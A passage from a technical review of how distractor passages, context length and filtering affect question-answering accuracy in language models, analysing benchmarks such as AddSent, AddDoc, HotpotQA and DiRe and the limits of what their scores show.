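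Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely dropped until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then it dropped steeply. A threshold like that would fit Llama-3.1-8B's scores quite well. In the fuller calculation, 1% hard distractors leaves the evidence's share above 0.35, and the model lost only 1.5 points. At 10%, the share is about 0.10, and the model lost 14.5 points. This match is only suggestive, since the threshold comes from a different model and task.

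Neither study establishes that lost attention causes the errors. Liu only observed attention. Gao and colleagues tried to change it by dividing every logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9. This widens all the margins and should give the evidence more weight, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They point out that the model was trained with unscaled logits, so the change may have disrupted it in other ways.

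### Random passages and filtering

The formula treats filler as nearly harmless. That is reasonable for a repeated text about grass and sky, but real passages are different, especially in multi-hop questions. These are the HotpotQA accuracies at 128K with a single kind of filler:

| Model | Repeated text | Random Wikipedia passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
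| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

On HotpotQA, random passages lowered the scores of two of the four models almost as much as hard distractors did. On Natural Questions, random passages did not lower Qwen3-Next-80B's score, but hard distractors lowered it by 14 points. One possible reason for the difference is that a multi-hop question, the kind HotpotQA uses, doesn't name its bridge entity, so the document about that entity may look no more relevant than a random one. A lower HotpotQA score in a very long context is therefore poor evidence that the wording of the distractors misled the model.

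The filtering experiments raise a similar problem. Many retrieval systems filter passages before a model reads them, which both removes distractors and shortens the text. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues started with two contexts of 131K tokens that mixed hard and random passages, and shortened each in steps of about 20K:

| Context | Filter Hard: share of hard distractors | Filter Random: share of hard distractors |
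|---|---|---|
| 131K | 80% | 20% |
| 89K | 71% | 29% |
| 47K | 44% | 56% |
| 27K | 3% | 97% |

Gao and colleagues shortened contexts by removing either only hard distractors (Filter Hard) or only random passages (Filter Random). As the context shrank to 47K tokens, accuracy rose almost equally under both methods for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The results diverged only in the last step, when Filter Hard had removed nearly every hard distractor. In another experiment, they held the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80% while shortening the context. Accuracy rose as the text got shorter, and the share made little difference. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, unless it removes hard distractors almost completely.

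Their main results on Natural Questions allow a rough estimate of the sizes involved, because they include settings close to the start and end of each filter:

| Model | 128K, 80% hard | 32K, 3% hard | 128K, 20% hard | 32K, 100% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 83.5 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 61.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 18 points when the context went from 128K with 80% hard distractors to 32K with 3%. It rose by 10 points when the context went from 128K with 20% hard distractors to 32K with 100%, even though the number of hard distractors increased slightly. The second result is hard to reconcile with the attention formula. If random passages had as little weight as the repeated text, removing them would barely change the denominator, and accuracy should have stayed about the same.

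Length is not a full explanation either. When the filler was the repeated text, going from 4K to 128K tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by only two points, though it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.5. For Llama, filtering probably helps because it removes text that competes for attention to some degree, rather than because it shortens the context.

Liu makes a similar argument against the earlier finding that accuracy drops with length even when a model can attend only to the relevant words. That experiment hides the filler but leaves the relevant words as far apart as before. Liu repeated it on the secret-code task with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32K tokens. Accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when the same filler was visible. The gaps may lower accuracy because they don't occur in training. Length can still reduce accuracy, however. On a set of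 exam questions, 4K tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

A filter strict enough to remove nearly all the distractors may also remove the evidence. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 100 HotpotQA questions. They kept the original ten paragraphs and added others until the context reached a set length. The model's EM was 66% at 4K tokens, 65% at 32K and 57% at 512K, where a typical context had 3,711 paragraphs. The first 200 extra paragraphs had no visible effect, presumably because most were off topic and the original hard distractors were already there.

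They then used BM25 to keep only the 16 paragraphs that best matched the question. At 512K, this lost at least one supporting document in 21% of the questions, and overall EM rose by only two points. On the questions where both supporting documents were kept, EM rose from 59.5% to 70.9%. Keeping 192 paragraphs lost fewer supporting documents and raised overall EM to 64%, although with 100 questions that seven-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

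### The strongest of many distractors

Gao and colleagues' formula adds up the weight of all the distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues look instead at the single strongest one. They assume that the evidence has a logit of at most γ, while the logits of N distractors vary independently around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If any distractor's logit exceeds a threshold t, which lies a fixed distance from γ, the evidence gets too little attention and accuracy falls to a base level a₀. Accuracy then has an upper limit:

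$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

A single distractor stays below the threshold with probability Φ(t/σ), and all N do with probability Φ(t/σ)^N, which approaches zero as N grows even if Φ(t/σ) is close to 1. To prevent this, the evidence's logit has to rise roughly in line with the expected largest logit among N distractors, which is about σ√(2 log N). This grows slowly, from about 3.0σ for a hundred distractors to 3.7σ for a thousand and 4.3σ for ten thousand.

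The sum in Gao and colleagues' formula sets a stricter requirement. When hard distractors dominate, a tenfold increase in their number means the margin must grow by log 10, or about 2.3, to keep the evidence's share of attention the same. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a related result, that if a fixed fraction of the tokens have logits close to the evidence's, the evidence's share of attention approaches zero as the text grows. The two requirements are compatible because Ghaffari and colleagues derive a minimum from the strongest distractor alone and ignore the combined weight of the others.

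Their theory doesn't necessarily predict a sharp first drop. Apart from the base level, it has the same form as the formula that fitted the AddDoc baseline, where losses build up steadily.

The direct test of the theory was very small. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in passages from a novel, added decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing, and asked GPT-4o to find the fact. In ten trials at each passage length, GPT-4o was right all ten times with 100 surrounding sentences, and eight times each with 300, 500 and 1,000. The decline therefore comes from six errors in 40 trials. If length made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that none of the six fell in the shortest passages. Accuracy was also flat from 300 sentences on, whereas the theory predicts that it keeps falling until it reaches the base level.

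In a second experiment, with Gemma-3-4B, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the number of surrounding sentences at 50 and varied how many were decoys. Accuracy fell much more steeply than in the first experiment. Gemma was right in all 15 trials without decoys, in ten with one, in five with two and in one with five. The decoys contradicted the evidence, matching it word for word except for the number, so this may not be the first-drop effect, though it looks similar. Guessing between the evidence and the decoys would have given about seven or eight right answers with one decoy, five with two and two or three with five.

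When the other sentences gave a "backup code" instead, which makes them valid distractors, Gemma made no mistakes with 20, 50 or 100 of them. Liu found the same contrast in contexts of up to 2K tokens, where accuracy stayed at 97–100% with statements about the codes of other things but fell to 25–52% with at least one rival code for the same thing. Valid distractors can still cause errors in such tests, but few. In a third test by Ghaffari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 made four errors in 36 trials and GPT-4.1 made two in 60 when given 299 records in the same format as the evidence, each about a different fictional character.

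### Real documents and newer models

*MUDDLE* tests whether hard distractors that are whole documents do more harm than other text of the same length. It has 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. Each source document appears alone or with two or four added documents of 10 to 40 pages. The added documents are either on the same topic as the source or taken from the hard distractors for other questions, so the two kinds are similar in length and style.

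| Model | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Only gpt-5-mini did consistently worse with hard distractors than with random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. Pooling the two document counts gives p = 0.016, which is modest evidence because it comes from one model out of three and a single run. The comparison also didn't fully control for length, since with two added documents the typical context was about 11% longer for hard distractors than for random ones.

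With two hard distractors, gpt-5-mini lost 2.6 points, and with two more it lost another 3.0, while grok-4.3 lost 1.1 and then 5.1. At this scale, with only a few documents and small losses, there is no sign that the losses are concentrated at the start.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is a report from a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one experiment, a long text contains a sentence on the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors, which they placed at random positions, either one at a time or all together:

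- The best tip came from a college *professor*.
- The classmate's *worst* advice was to write each essay in five styles.
- The best advice came from a classmate *in high school*.
- The narrator used to think that some other advice from the college classmate was the best, but no longer does.

All four are valid distractors, much like AddSent's sentences. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Some distractors did more harm than others. In one combination of texts, the high-school sentence and the one about the worst advice accounted for most of the wrong answers. The gap between one distractor and four therefore depends partly on which sentence is used alone, which a curve based only on their number would hide. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to state that they could find no answer, while the GPT models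 more often gave a distractor's answer confidently.

Passage length can also change the result. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) reports that replacing hard distractors with unrelated passages raised a Qwen model's EM by 4.5 points when passages were 50 words long, but did not raise it when they were 80 words long. Longer passages may keep more of the context that shows which passage answers the question.

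Results for newer models also suggest that length alone need not lower scores much. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in long texts, found no statistically significant decline between 200K and 922K tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Switching the filler between types such as essays, code and Wikipedia text had no clear effect either. But this kind of filler isn't chosen to resemble an answer, so the results don't show how much the first hard distractor would lower the same models' scores.

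## What a fall in the score shows

AddDoc's central result is a fall in accuracy for regularly trained models, which learned from HotpotQA without altered copies. Jiang and Bansal tested four such models on the original questions, and again with four copies at random places. Scores are EM:

| Model | No copies | 4 copies | Points lost | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 | 37% |
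| One-hop + evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 | 21% |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 | 27% |
| Two-hop + evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 | 30% |

The one-hop baseline compares the question with the context once and then predicts where the answer starts and ends. The two-hop model adds a *control unit*, which weights each word of the question and changes the weights between steps. In the Schmeichel question, the largest weights should fall first on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" and then on the part about what the IFFHS voted him. Jiang and Bansal trained this model to pick out the bridge entity after the first step. The "+ evidence" versions also mark the supporting sentences.

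Which model is the most robust depends on the measure. The two-hop model has the highest score with the copies present, but the one-hop model with evidence training loses the least, both in points and as a share of its score. The two-hop model's lead is 0.71 points, or about 53 of the 7,405 questions in the development set, which could easily arise by chance. The difference in points lost is larger, at 3.85.

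The score with the copies is more useful for choosing a model to read texts full of misleading pages. The loss better shows how far a model's ordinary score overstates its reading ability, but it tends to be smaller for models with lower ordinary scores. When Jiang and Bansal removed the training on bridge entities from the two-hop model, its score fell to 43.31 without copies and 31.80 with them. The loss shrank from 12.97 points to 11.51, and from 27.2% of the ordinary score to 26.6%. Judged by its loss, the weaker model is slightly more robust, even though it answers fewer questions correctly in both conditions.

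The effect of evidence training is also hard to interpret. It reduced the fall in the one-hop model's score by 6.5 points, which Jiang and Bansal explain by saying that a model has to complete the first hop to find the supporting sentences. The same reasoning should apply to the two-hop model, but its score fell by 1.1 points more with the training than without it. They suggest that the two-hop model specialises in predicting answers when it doesn't have the extra task. This might explain why it scores higher without the training, but not why its score falls less.

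### How much of the test changed

AddDoc does not change the text for comparison questions, which make up as much as 21% of the development set, so a model's whole loss comes from the other 79%. On those questions, the one-hop baseline lost 15.65 / 0.79 = 19.8 points. The same correction gives 11.5 points for the one-hop model with evidence training, 16.4 for the two-hop model and 17.9 for the two-hop model with evidence training. The correction raises every loss by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

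Even among the altered questions, only some offer the shortcut that the copies block. At the 52% rate that Jiang and Bansal found among bridge questions, these would make up about 41% of the whole test. If the baseline answered 42% of them correctly, as it did overall, it could have lost at most about 17 points on them. This estimate is rough, because the hand count was small and the baseline probably did better than average on questions with a shortcut, but it suggests that the actual loss of 15.65 points is large compared with what the copies could have affected.

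All these losses are in EM. F1 gives partial credit for fake answers that are nearly identical to the correct ones, so losses in F1 would also depend on how many words the answers have.

### Worst-case scores and human readers

The losses on AddSent look much bigger, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. AddSent counts only a model's worst answer over up to five sentences, whereas AddOneSent uses one at random. Jia and Liang ran both on sixteen published models, using 1,000 SQuAD questions, and also tested people. These are some of the F1 scores:

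| Reader | No distractor | AddOneSent | AddSent | Points lost on AddSent | Share lost on AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 51% |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 41% |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 54% |
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 52% |
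| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 13.1 | 14% |

The sixteen models date from 2016 and 2017. Logistic regression, the simplest, lost the fewest points but had the lowest score on both tests. As a share of the original score, its loss was the tenth smallest.

Adding one randomly chosen sentence lowered the models' scores by an average of 28.8 points, and using the worst sentence instead lowered them by another 10.2. Human scores fell by 3.4 points with a random sentence and by another 9.7 with the worst one, so most of the human drop, unlike the models', came from using the worst sentence.

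Worst-case scoring lowers the result of any reader who sometimes makes mistakes, even if the added sentences do nothing at all. Suppose a reader answers correctly with probability v each time, and errors on different attempts are independent. The chance of being right on all k attempts is

$$v^k$$

With v = 0.926, that is 79.4% for three attempts and 68.1% for five. Real errors are not independent, because a question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the others, but the calculation shows that ordinary errors could account for people's score of 79.5 on AddSent even if the added sentences distracted no one. Jia and Liang make the same point and prefer the AddOneSent score for people. They took the majority answer of three crowd workers for each version of a question, so even these figures come from small panels that sometimes make mistakes.

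The extra loss for models is not just noise of this kind. Jia and Liang also tested each of four models on the sentences that had worked best against the others. BiDAF Ensemble scored 46.9 with random sentences, 39.1 with sentences chosen against a single Match-LSTM model and 34.2 with sentences chosen against itself. More than half of the extra loss therefore remained when the sentences were chosen against another model, so some sentences are more misleading than others for several models. The rest of the extra loss depends on the particular model.

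Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, considers the extreme case of this selection, a test consisting only of examples that a given model gets wrong. Anyone can build such a test against any model that makes mistakes, and the model will score zero on it. One could also build such a test against a careful person, since people disagree about some answers. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability. AddSent is less extreme because it keeps questions even when none of the distractor sentences misleads the model. AddOneSent and AddDoc avoid the problem because neither uses the model to choose distractors.

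### Where the wrong answers come from

A score could fall even if no wrong answer came from a distractor, for example because the added text makes the context longer. To check this, both teams took the questions a model had answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, and looked at where the new answers came from. On AddSent, 96.6% of the models' new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Jiang and Bansal found that 96.3% of the one-hop baseline's new wrong answers included text from at least one altered copy.

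These rates are far above chance. If the model picked documents at random, four copies in a context of ten to fourteen documents would account for 29–40% of its wrong answers. On AddSent, only 27.3% of people's wrong answers came from the added sentence. That sentence is about a sixth of a typical SQuAD paragraph, so people chose it only somewhat more often than they would have if their errors were random.

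However, the criterion for AddDoc is loose, because an answer that runs across several documents, as some did, will often overlap a copy by chance. The rate also doesn't measure how often a model errs. After retraining raised the baseline's score with four copies by 11 points, its answer still overlapped a copy in 95.4% of the remaining failures.

The location of the answer shows that the copies distracted the model, but not which part of its reasoning went wrong. In the question about Sachin Warrier's employer, at least three different errors can produce the answer "Delhi":

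- The model never looks for the employer and searches only for a headquarters. This is the shortcut that AddDoc targets.
- It identifies Tata Consultancy Services correctly and then takes the city from the wrong page, because the two pages are nearly identical.
- It finds both facts and fails to connect them, so it has no reason to prefer one page to the other.

Jiang and Bansal conclude from its score that the baseline was using shortcuts instead of reasoning over two hops. That is plausible for a model that compares the question with the context only once. The smaller loss after evidence training supports this conclusion for the one-hop model but not for the two-hop one. A more direct check would compare the loss on questions that have a shortcut with the loss on those that don't. If shortcuts are the cause, most of the loss should be in the first group.

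Asking about each hop separately would also help. Bhuiya and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions without altered copies. They asked each question whole and also as two simpler ones, and counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.5. (That rule would accept "IFFHS World's Best Defender".)

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whole question and both parts right | 41.4% |
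| Whole question right, at least one part wrong | 10.7% |
| Both parts right, whole question wrong | 25% |

About a fifth of the model's right answers therefore came without correct answers to both parts, which suggests a shortcut. The proportion was close to half in earlier systems trained on HotpotQA. But in a quarter of all questions, the model answered both parts correctly and still got the full question wrong, so it can also fail without skipping a hop. With an altered copy in the context, the same method could distinguish the three errors in the Warrier example. A model that names the right employer but puts that employer's headquarters in Delhi has confused the pages. A model that gets both parts right but the full question wrong has failed to connect the parts.

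### Questions that one document answers

A right answer with the copies present is no proof of multi-hop reasoning either, since some questions need only one document. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs in order to answer them:

| Type | Share | Example | Could better distractors make it need both documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | It already does |
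| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer | Yes |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures | No |
| Single fact | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | No |
| Wrong or unclear reference answer | 4% | – | – |

Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the part about shipbuilding. A distractor about another company's founder does not change the answer, and one about a second founder of Kaiser Ventures would be invalid. A careful reader who never combines documents could therefore answer 34% of bridge questions, whatever valid distractors are added. Errors on these questions still show careless matching, but correct answers are not evidence of a second hop.

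Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, tried to remove such questions by running a model that reads one paragraph at a time on all 7,405 development questions and discarding every question on which it scored above zero F1. This left 1,653 questions, or 22%. Their model scored 70.21 F1 on the full set, slightly above the single-paragraph model's 68.65. On the remaining questions, their model scored 44.57 and a simpler model that read pairs of paragraphs scored 30.07.

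The single-paragraph model scored zero there only because the questions were chosen from those it had failed, which is the situation Bowman describes. The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, since a model usually fails those. If 4% of all bridge questions have wrong reference answers and the filter kept all of them, they would make up about 14% of the remaining set. The comparison between the other two models is more informative than either score, though the filter does not guarantee that the remaining questions require two hops.

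### When the score does not fall

If adding a valid distractor changes a model's right answer to a wrong one, the model has a weakness, whatever its exact cause. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because the model may have reasoned correctly or used a shortcut that this distractor does not block.

*Contrast sets* have the same limitation. These are groups of slightly altered test examples that researchers write to see whether a model's answers change when they should. According to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), they have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can expose a fault but cannot confirm that a model is sound. This is because nobody can write and label every possible variation of an example. The same applies to ordinary test sets and adversarial ones like Jia and Liang's.

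AddDoc blocks only one shortcut, so a model could still avoid its distractors in other ways, such as rejecting implausible pages. Jiang and Bansal include a real document containing each altered copy's new title, so Bhuiya and colleagues are not quite right to say that the copies stand alone and mention nothing that appears elsewhere in the context. But the copies have no link to anything the question mentions, and a model could favour pages that have one without working out what the link is. Llama-2-13B lost nothing on AddDoc but lost 11 to 15 F1 points on Bhuiya and colleagues' distractors, which form complete false chains.

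### Taking a document away

Another kind of test removes evidence instead of adding distractors. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) measures *disconnected reasoning*, or DiRe, in which a model finds an answer without using one supporting document to interpret the other. In its example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. The answer is India, which a model can find by looking for the only country in the text with a date of independence, without finding out when the Cold War began.

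The test gives the model each question twice, once without the first supporting document and once without the second. It then keeps whichever of the two answers the model is more confident in. Let v_q be the model's F1 on question q with the full context, and let u_q be the F1 of the answer kept from the two shortened contexts. The part of the score that disconnected reasoning could account for is

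$$\mathrm{DiRe} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\min(v_q,\,u_q)$$

Taking the smaller of the two scores means a question counts only to the extent that the model also answers it correctly with the full context. Subtracting DiRe from the ordinary score leaves the part of the score for which the model needed both documents at once.

XLNet-Base, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points remained after the subtraction. A much simpler model in the style of HotpotQA's 2018 baseline scored 60.2, and about the same number of points remained. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent progress from the simpler model to XLNet came from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, they applied the test to a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its scores with and without the missing documents were nearly identical, as expected for a model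 that cannot combine information from different paragraphs.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model may behave differently when text is removed just because it never saw such inputs in training. Trivedi and colleagues had tried to allow for this by also testing the models after training them on shortened contexts, using 1% or 5% of the available examples. The results hardly changed. A HotpotQA context with nine paragraphs instead of ten is also fairly normal input, unlike a question with half its words missing.

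Trivedi and colleagues used the same method to compare datasets. They trained XLNet on shortened contexts, so that it would learn whatever disconnected reasoning each dataset allowed, and scored both its answers and its choice of supporting sentences. On Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc data, XLNet still reached 47 F1. Trivedi and colleagues also built an alternative that adds versions of each question with a supporting document missing, and a model gets credit only if it recognises that these versions can't be answered. XLNet reached 36 F1 on that data, and 33 when they combined it with AddDoc. AddDoc therefore allows a lot of disconnected reasoning, and a high score on it can't rule that out.

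### Could ignore the document, or did ignore it

A model that answers correctly with a document missing did not need that document, but it may still use the document when it is present. A person who has Peter Schmeichel's page but not Kasper's can still sensibly answer "World's Best Goalkeeper", because no other honour fits. The same person might well use Kasper's page if it were there.

People can answer well with a document missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 bridge questions, leaving out the supporting document that doesn't contain the answer. The students scored 82.06 F1, while a different group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.37. The first group's score was 94% of the second's, but this doesn't show that graduate students can't combine two paragraphs.

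In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this distinction on another task, where models classify whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, RoBERTa, a 2019 model, was right 70% of the time given only half of the input and 91% of the time given all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a model had probably solved through surface patterns and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara.

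A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old label and been wrong every time. RoBERTa chose the new label in 76–90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "implies". It had therefore learned to use the premise in most cases, even though an easier method was available. This doesn't show that XLNet did the same on HotpotQA, but it means the 17.5 points are better read as the part of XLNet's score that *required* both documents. XLNet may have connected documents on other questions too.

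Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on the DiRe data, and they describe the test as removing the paragraph that supplies the link. The model scored 68.7 F1 on 4,174 complete examples and 44.2 on 5,000 shortened ones. They take the lower score as evidence that the model exploits shortcuts. But the model kept 64% of its score, a smaller share than the graduate students kept, so the same reasoning would imply that people rely on shortcuts even more.

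The size of the loss is also uncertain. The two sets differ in size, so the comparison is not question by question. In another part of the same study, Llama-2-13B scored only 50.8 on HotpotQA with a similar prompt. Against that figure, the missing paragraph would have lowered its score by 6.6 points instead of 24.5.

Memory also complicates the test for language models. If a model learned in training that Sachin Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, it can connect the two facts properly without the page about Warrier. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises a model that does this. Asking the questions with no documents would show how many a model can answer from memory, but it would not detect a model that had memorised the missing link and not the final answer.

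A wrong answer on a shortened context can also mislead, because a model may need both documents and still not reason from them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes two datasets built to contain trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input. Models that saw part of the input failed, but a model that saw all of it could score perfectly by using the pattern.

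Removing a document and adding a distractor are more informative together than separately. The first reveals whether a shortcut is enough to find the answer, and the second sets the shortcut against the evidence, much as the rewritten premises did. For a question that a model answers correctly in its original form, the most likely explanations are:

| | Right with the distractor | Wrong with the distractor |
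|---|---|---|
| **Right without the linking document** | The model remembers the link, has a shortcut that the distractor doesn't block, or uses the document when it is there | The model follows the shortcut that the distractor blocks |
| **Wrong without the linking document** | The model uses both documents, though perhaps only through a pattern that spans them | The model uses the linking document, but the distractor misleads it at a later step |

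In AddDoc's overall score, both cells in the right-hand column count as errors, but only the upper cell represents the reasoning shortcut that Jiang and Bansal set out to detect.

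## Training on distractors and testing again

A model may follow distractors only because its training never penalised doing so. Researchers can check this by adding distractors to the training data and repeating the test. The score nearly always rises, but the model may not be reading better. It may have learned to recognise the distractors by a feature they share, as the models trained on AddSent did when the distractor always came last. To tell which, researchers need another test whose distractors lack that feature.

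### AddDoc after training

Jiang and Bansal made versions of HotpotQA's training examples with four copies at random places. They added a random 40% of these to the full original training set. The scores below are EM, and each gap is the difference from the same model's score without copies.

| Model | 4 copies, regular training | 4 copies, adversarial training | Change without copies | Gap left, 4 copies | Gap left, 8 copies |
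|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 26.67 | 37.65 | −0.77 | 3.90 | 7.41 |
| One-hop + evidence | 34.00 | 44.65 | +2.00 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| Two-hop | 34.71 | 40.72 | −1.97 | 4.99 | 8.45 |
| Two-hop + evidence | 32.30 | 46.87 | +0.67 | 0.21 | 2.80 |

On the four-copy test, the baseline gained 11 points. The two-hop model with evidence training gained 14.6 and reached 46.87, almost the same as its 47.08 on the unaltered test. With eight copies it scored 44.28, which is 2.8 points below its unaltered score. A longer context may explain part of that gap, since the make-up of the eight-copy test is unclear. Still, a model that had learned to go from Sachin Warrier to his employer and then to the employer's headquarters should lose little when the context contains eight pages about other companies instead of four.

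The one-hop model with evidence training did nearly as well. In Jiang and Bansal's table, its score after training is less than half a point from its ordinary score, though their introduction describes the result as still poor by comparison and attributes this to the one-hop design. That description fits the baseline without evidence training better. So either a one-hop model can learn to connect documents, or the four-copy test doesn't require connecting them. The first is possible because this model also compares every word of the context with every other word, which gives it some way to link one page to another. The single-paragraph model that Min and colleagues retrained had no way to do this, and it still recovered about two thirds of the score it had lost to their selected distractors.

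Jiang and Bansal drew the fake titles and answers for training from the training set and those for the test from the development set, so memorising particular fake names would not help a model much. They also inserted the distractors at random, so position gave no clue. But other features of the distractors are the same in training and in the test. A random title seldom fits the text below it, as when a page titled with the name of a racing circuit describes an IT services company, and training could teach a model to reject such pages.

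The copies may even help a model locate the candidate answers. Five nearly identical pages in one context differ mainly in their titles and in the answer, so a model could learn to look where the pages differ. It would then only have to choose among the candidates, perhaps by how well each title fits its page. Jiang and Bansal's four tests can't rule this out, because they vary the number and position of the copies but not how the copies are made.

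### Which parts of the two-hop model still help

Jiang and Bansal also tested the two-hop model, without evidence training, after removing either its control unit or its training on bridge entities. These are the EM scores with four copies:

| Model | Regular training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Without the control unit | 32.46 | 40.32 |
| Without bridge-entity training | 31.80 | 37.37 |
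| One-hop baseline (neither) | 26.67 | 37.65 |

They conclude that the control unit improves multi-hop reasoning, because the model with it scores higher in every condition. The unit raises the score by 2.25 points after regular training, but by only 0.40 after adversarial training, or about 30 questions out of 7,405. Either the examples with copies taught the model without the unit much the same skill, or they taught both models to avoid the copies in a way that makes the skill less important.

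The model with bridge-entity training scored 2.9 points higher than the version without it after regular training and 3.4 points higher after adversarial training. The version without it also uses separate layers for the two steps instead of shared ones, so bridge-entity training may not account for the whole difference. A two-hop model with a control unit but no bridge-entity training was 5 points ahead of the one-hop baseline after regular training and slightly behind it after adversarial training. The two-step design alone therefore gave no advantage once both models had been trained on altered copies.

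In tests with four copies, training on the evidence lowered the regularly trained two-hop model's score by 2.4 points but raised the adversarially trained one's by 6.2. In ordinary HotpotQA examples, a model can often find the answer without the first supporting document, so learning to mark that document's sentences may not help it answer. When the true page appears alongside four copies, those sentences help the model tell which page is the true one.

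### Fake answers and antonyms

Position was much the largest clue in the AddSent training data, but Wang and Bansal found a smaller one in the stock fake answers, which a model can learn never to pick. Their alternative draws a random answer of the same type from the SQuAD training data. They trained a model on each version, with distractors at random places in both, and tested it on prepended distractors:

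| Fake answers in training | F1, usual fake answers in the test | F1, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|
| One per type | 77.37 | 73.65 |
| Random | 77.45 | 77.06 |

After training on distractors with stock answers, the model's score fell by 3.7 points when the test used different answers, compared with 0.4 points after training with random answers. Training with random answers did not lower the score on the usual test, so the model could do just as well there without using the stock answers as a clue. It apparently learned to use them because they were in the training data.

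Wang and Bansal also tried to improve the model itself. Word vectors don't distinguish opposites well, because words like "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. They therefore used WordNet to give the model two extra signals for each word in the question: whether the paragraph contains a synonym of it, and whether it contains an antonym. They did the same for each word in the paragraph, checking it against the question.

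| Training | Extra signals | F1, no distractor | F1, AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Regular | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Adversarial | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The signals added 2.2 points to the AddSent score after regular training and 2.0 after adversarial training. These gains don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that plain SQuAD has too few examples for a model to learn to use the signals, and that the signals therefore help only in combination with adversarial training. Their effect on the ordinary score does depend on the training, since they recovered most of the 1.2 points lost to adversarial training.

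The two-point gain probably overstates how much the signals would help against misleading text from another source, because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet, and a signal based on WordNet flags the very words that the script changed. Unlike ignoring the last sentence, using such a signal isn't a trick, since knowing that "foreign" is the opposite of "domestic" is a real part of reading.

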